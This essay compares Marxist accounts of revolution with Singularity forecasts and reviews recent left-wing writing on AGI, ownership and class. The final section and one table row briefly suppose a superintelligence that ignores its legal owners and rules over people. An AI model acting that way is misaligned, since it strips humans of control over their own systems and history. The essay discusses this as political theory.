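Engels expected workers to take political power and turn the means of production into public property. A plan would replace competition, classes would disappear, and the state would die out because it had no class left to hold down. He called this "humanity's leap from the kingdom of necessity to the kingdom of freedom". Under capitalism, people suffer slumps much as they suffer bad weather, although their own actions cause the slumps. Engels compared learning to control such social forces with learning to harness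 the destructive electricity of lightning for the telegraph. After the leap, people would make their history deliberately for the first time, and would mostly get the results they intended.

State ownership alone did not meet his standard. In his view, a state that takes over industries while people go on working for wages becomes the "national capitalist", and exploits more citizens the more it owns. So neither the 5% of OpenAI that Altman offered nor the 50% share tax that Sanders proposed would break with capitalism, and nationalising every AI company might not either.

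Engels believed that by 1877 industry could already secure a full life for everyone, so the leap did not depend on a future machine. He was probably too hopeful, since most of the world's people were then farming with hand tools and animals, but AGI would make it far easier to provide that life. He argued that societies had split into classes because labour yielded barely more than people needed, so only a few could stop labouring to govern, study and think. If that was the cause, a machine that did nearly all intellectual work should remove it. It is less certain that classes would then disappear, because people who hold property can keep it long after the original reason for their privilege has gone.

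### Vinge's break and Marx's

Vinge compared the Singularity with the rise of human life on Earth. Engels made a similar comparison about the end of competition for a living, which he saw as Darwin's struggle for existence carried over into society. He thought that people would be "marked off from the rest of the animal kingdom" only when that competition ended. Vinge, by contrast, expected the Singularity to put people in the animals' position.

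If superintelligent machines governed the world kindly and well, but nobody could understand or change their decisions, Vinge would recognise this as his Singularity. For Engels it would still be the kingdom of necessity, because forces that people did not control would continue to govern their history.

The cultural critic Joshua Raulerson stresses the similarities between the Singularity and communist revolution in *The Most Radical Break* (2013), a chapter of a book about the Singularity in science fiction and technological culture. He takes his title from the *Communist Manifesto*, where Marx and Engels call the communist revolution the "most radical break with traditional property relations". He describes the Singularity as epochal, global, cataclysmic for those who live through it, and inexorable. He finds the same drama in Marxist accounts of revolution, and the same confidence that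 the event is scientifically certain.

The comparison is fair to much Marxist writing. Marx wrote in 1859 that people enter relations of production "independent of their will", and in 1877 Engels considered the capitalists' political and intellectual bankruptcy an open secret. Forecasters on both sides have also set their dates too early. Capitalism has outlived Engels by more than 130 years, and the ultraintelligent machine Good forecast did not appear before 2000.

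But Raulerson's parallel is more about the shape of the story than its content. The *Manifesto* describes a break in property relations. Kurzweil's curve runs from the evolution of life to the computer and does not include property, so either break could happen without the other.

| Outcome | Do machines surpass people? | Is there a new mode of production? | Does class society end? |
|---|---|---|---|
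| Companies own superhuman machines and still hire most people | Yes | No | No |
| Companies own superhuman machines and hire almost nobody | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone owns and controls superhuman machines in common | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone owns and controls today's machines in common | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody controls the superhuman machines | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

### Is AGI only hype?

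Many writers on the left avoid the question by denying that anything like AGI is on its way. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, an editorial reprinted from the autumn 2025 issue of the literary magazine n+1, calls AI "the weak, narrow, crude machine". It follows the linguist Emily Bender in arguing that a language model only recombines the texts it was trained on. It predicts that the investment bubble will burst and that AI's progress, which it describes as already slowing with GPT-5, will stall.

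That stall has not happened. The editors recalled that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had dismissed AI as a "degenerating research program" in his introduction to the 20th-anniversary edition of his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. They meant to show that the field's fortunes rise and fall, but the example works at least as well as a warning to sceptics. Noonan's belief that superintelligence lay centuries away now looks mistaken too.

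Villarreal (2026) criticises this denial from the Marxist side in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, an October essay in Cosmonaut, and finds it as incurious as the newspaper columns that n+1 had mocked. He borrows the phrase "remainder humanism" from the critic Leif Weatherby for the habit of calling truly human whatever machines cannot yet do, a category that shrinks with every new model. Villarreal grants that most of the mathematical breakthroughs came from applying known techniques where nobody had tried them, but machines could not do even that a year earlier. The Riemann proof followed within weeks. If finding such a proof is mere recombination, so is much of what mathematicians do.

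In November, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that it had given six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

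The two results are compatible. A proof is either valid or not, so a machine can try many approaches and discard the failures. Nobody can check a research report that way, and a model that rates its own work above better work will miss its flaws. AI in late 2026 therefore falls short of doing nearly all intellectual work at a human level, but "weak, narrow, crude" is no longer a sensible description of it.

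Some sceptics make smaller claims that are easier to defend. Costello's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), written for the American group Socialist Alternative, calls artificial intelligence "more of a clever marketing term than an accurate description". Costello is attacking the mystique that companies give their chatbots, and he accepts that the models are getting more sophisticated. A program can replace a worker even if "artificial intelligence" is a poor name for it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Canadian group Socialist Project, notes that at the start of the year the companies played down superintelligence in favour of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. That looked like a retreat, but by September OpenAI was suggesting that AGI had arrived.

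Portella's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (2026), an essay in the art journal e-flux, combines a poor forecast with a good warning. He wrote in June that the models cannot reason in any meaningful sense and that feeding them more data was bringing diminishing returns. A defender could still define reasoning so that the Riemann proof does not count, but then we could infer nothing about what the machines can do from the claim that they cannot reason.

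He warns that films have taught people to fear robots that wake up. He worries more that companies and governments will put faulty systems that never wake up in charge of society, and so create "a planetary-scale hell on autopilot". This could happen with much weaker machines than those of 2026, because an employer may replace a translator with a program that does the job worse if it is cheap enough.

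Part of n+1's programme still holds for the same reason. Its editors praised the contract that the Writers Guild of America won in 2023, under which studios may neither replace screenwriters with AI nor require them to use it. Such a contract is useful even when the AI is bad, and it becomes more useful as the AI improves.

### Is capitalism the real danger?

Writers for the Trotskyist group now called the Revolutionary Communist International consider AI powerful but blame capitalism for the harm it does. Morley (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a paragraph arguing that AI is unlikely to become conscious, then reveals that ChatGPT wrote it in his style in under ten seconds. He compares people who expect superintelligence to the sects that expected the second coming of Christ. He argues that machines do enslave people under capitalism, without needing minds of their own.

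When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he warned of an intelligence explosion in which AI would improve itself. Wittekindt (2026), in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, replies that this is "an impossibility" with today's technology. He explains that developers made most of their progress by using ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much data and computing power. If each tenfold increase brings one equal step forward, four steps need 10,000 times as much, and nobody can keep that up for long. He also argues that the models owe their abilities to knowledge that humanity built up collectively, which a few companies took without payment and now sell back.

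But self-improvement could come from more than size. A system that found better training methods would reduce the resources needed for every later step. Models can also learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves, so the supply of human writing need not limit them. Epoch's results favour Wittekindt for now, since a system with poor research judgement would make a poor AI researcher. His claim is still too strong, and because he limits it to today's technology, it may not hold for the next model.

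His case against capitalism does not need it anyway. If machines could improve themselves, a race between companies to build them would be more dangerous, which would make the Marxist complaint that competition forces owners to take such risks more urgent.

Michael Rechtenwald's 2013 article in the journal Insurgent Notes, *The Singularity and Socialism*, relies much less on predictions about AI. He makes the familiar objection that Singularitarians leave the social order in place, offering nanorobots instead of a confrontation with owners. He also points out that it was inconsistent for Singularitarians to treat the future they wanted as inevitable and yet petition the UN Secretary-General to take it seriously, since they would have had no need to if it were bound to happen.

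Rechtenwald does not accept that life after the Singularity is nearly impossible to imagine. He attributes that view to Kurzweil, though it fits Vinge better. Extrapolating from existing conditions, he expects governments to use superhuman machines for surveillance and war, and the wealthy few to use biological enhancement to justify their position. The machines would then strengthen the old class relations instead of breaking with them.

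This forecast has been fairly accurate about surveillance and weapons, which also worry Amodei, but less accurate about access. Rechtenwald thought that an open, decentralised intelligence explosion was "unfathomable" under class society, yet Chinese companies now release capable models that anyone can download. Competition can spread a technology more widely than its owners as a group would like. But it has not spread the data centres, and people who download a model still have to earn a living.

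The Marxist economist Michael Roberts has been testing similar ideas on his blog for more than a decade. In a series of posts from 2015, he argued that robots would not take over work soon. The first post, which CESRAN published as *Robots and AI*, disputes Paul Mason's belief that networks were replacing the old struggle between capital and labour. The last describes a robotics contest run by a Pentagon research agency, in which the robots had an hour to complete eight tasks that would take a person less than ten minutes, and failed at many of them. Roberts partly blamed investors, because they direct research to whatever is most profitable, which may not be what would raise output most.

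In *AI*, a post from 2 December, Roberts (2026) returns to the subject after the Riemann proof, which he calls almost incomprehensible to anybody. He reports that the leading AI companies now see the prospect as immediate, though it had seemed science fiction or "eons away". His own earlier estimate no longer looks reliable, at least for intellectual work.

In his 2015 series, Roberts also forecast that the falling rate of profit would bring "crises and social explosions" that would stop automation long before it was complete. The forecast rests on the labour theory of value and requires profits to fall fast enough to halt investment before the machines are ready. That was plausible when Roberts thought there might be a century to go, but if AGI is only a few years away, it could arrive before the crisis does. A crash in AI shares might delay AGI without preventing it, just as the dot-com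 crash ruined many companies while the internet kept growing.

In June, Roberts was still stressing the size of the investment bubble. Roberts (2026) adds in *Just one big trade* that if AI does succeed for capital, it will be at the working class's expense. Workers would thus lose from the recession if the technology disappointed investors and from layoffs if it didn't. This part of his view doesn't depend on how good the machines turn out to be, and neither does his 2015 conclusion that common or private ownership will decide whether a robot economy is a utopia or a dystopia.

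### Would AGI found a new economic order?

Villarreal is unusual among Marxists in expecting AGI and basing his politics on it. In 2023 he guessed in Cosmonaut that "artificial universal machines" might appear by 2040, and in October 2026 he stood by that date. He means machines that could do any kind of labour, including manual work, so his forecast depends on dexterous robots as well as better language models. He expects them to begin a new phase of class struggle and establish a "new economic logic".

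Villarreal bases the forecast on a theory of language. Many critics accept that models handle language well but deny that this is intelligence. He replies that thinking consists of learning and using linguistic signs, so a system that does this better thinks better. The Riemann proof fits his view better than Bender's. Epoch's findings suggest that something else matters too, perhaps the judgement people acquire by working on long projects and seeing which ones fail. A date of 2040 leaves time for models to develop it, though the companies expect to need much less.

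In 2023 Villarreal went further and described language models as subjects of a sort. He used Louis Althusser's idea of interpellation, the process by which society calls people into roles. When a policeman shouts "hey, you" and a passer-by turns round, she becomes a suspect in her own eyes. Villarreal saw something similar when a user tells a chatbot that it is a reporter and it then writes as one. But he argued that class struggle would decide the path of AI, and noted that shorter working weeks had historically come from workers' struggles and not from inventions. Workers won those struggles, however, against employers who still needed them.

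Other Marxists think that machines might join the struggle against capitalism. According to Hughes (2026), in *Free Robot Labour!* the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly argues that AI agents could become real workers who produce surplus value. Capitalists would then have the same incentive as before to turn the agents into "free labour", precarious workers with the right to sell their work, and the agents would become comrades in the struggle for postcapitalism. *Robo-Revolution*, an article on humanoid robots and AI, also considers whether robots could become a revolutionary class, and suggests that continuing capitalist relations could produce new social groups.

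If Kelly were right, machines could match or surpass people without a rupture in Marx's sense, since wage labour would continue with machines as the new workers. But the incentive he describes is doubtful, because an owner who can switch an AI off when business is slow gains nothing by giving it rights.

### A class society after capitalism

The positions that depend on AI being weak have fared worst in 2026, among them n+1's claim of a stall, Portella's denial that machines reason, and Roberts's expectation of a long wait for AGI. Villarreal's argument for a new economic logic requires highly capable AI and remains untested. The claims about ownership and competition hold however capable AI becomes, but they do not settle which kind of break AGI would bring.

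Roberts's second post of 2015 suggests an answer that is awkward for Marx. Roberts argued that an economy in which robots did everything would no longer be capitalist, and compared it with ancient Rome. Roman landowners used debt, wartime requisition and violence to drive small farmers off the land, and replaced them with cheap slaves captured abroad. Many of the farmers moved to the cities, where they took menial jobs or begged. The owners of the robots would live like the Roman landowners, consuming what the robots made without having to sell it at a profit. They might also fight one another. In Roberts's example, the owner of the best robots has no reason to share the product with the other 99 owners.

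Marx counted ancient society and capitalism as different modes of production, so a move to Roberts's robot economy would be a break by Marx's standard. But it would only replace one class society with another, and Marx called capitalism the last antagonistic form of production. That forecast would be false if the owners of AGI kept it and stopped hiring people.

AGI would undermine Marx and Engels's reasons for the forecast. They expected old property relations to give way when they obstructed the growth of production. But private ownership might not obstruct growth in an economy where machines designed and built better machines, because production would not depend on the skill or goodwill of the people excluded from ownership. Engels also expected capitalism to create the class that would overthrow it, a working class that "abolishes itself as proletariat" by taking power. The owners of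 AGI could instead abolish the working class by no longer employing it.

A Marxist could reply that Marx offered the preface only as the "guiding principle" of his studies, and that Roberts expects the struggle over the robots to go on. But Rome is not an encouraging precedent. The city's poor won free grain, which the emperors kept distributing for centuries, partly to prevent riots, but they did not get the land back.

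Marx's standard fits least well if nobody controls the machines. Relations of production hold between people, so it would be hard to say who owned the means of production if a superintelligence made all the decisions and ignored its legal owners. That change would be a rupture by Vinge's standard, but Marx's has no category for it. Roberts seems aware of the difficulty, since he starts his December post by asking whether AI could replace humanity as well as human labour. Under such a superintelligence, "wage" and "capital" might be obsolete, as Kurzweil's rupture requires, but "alienation" would still apply because something people had made would rule over them.
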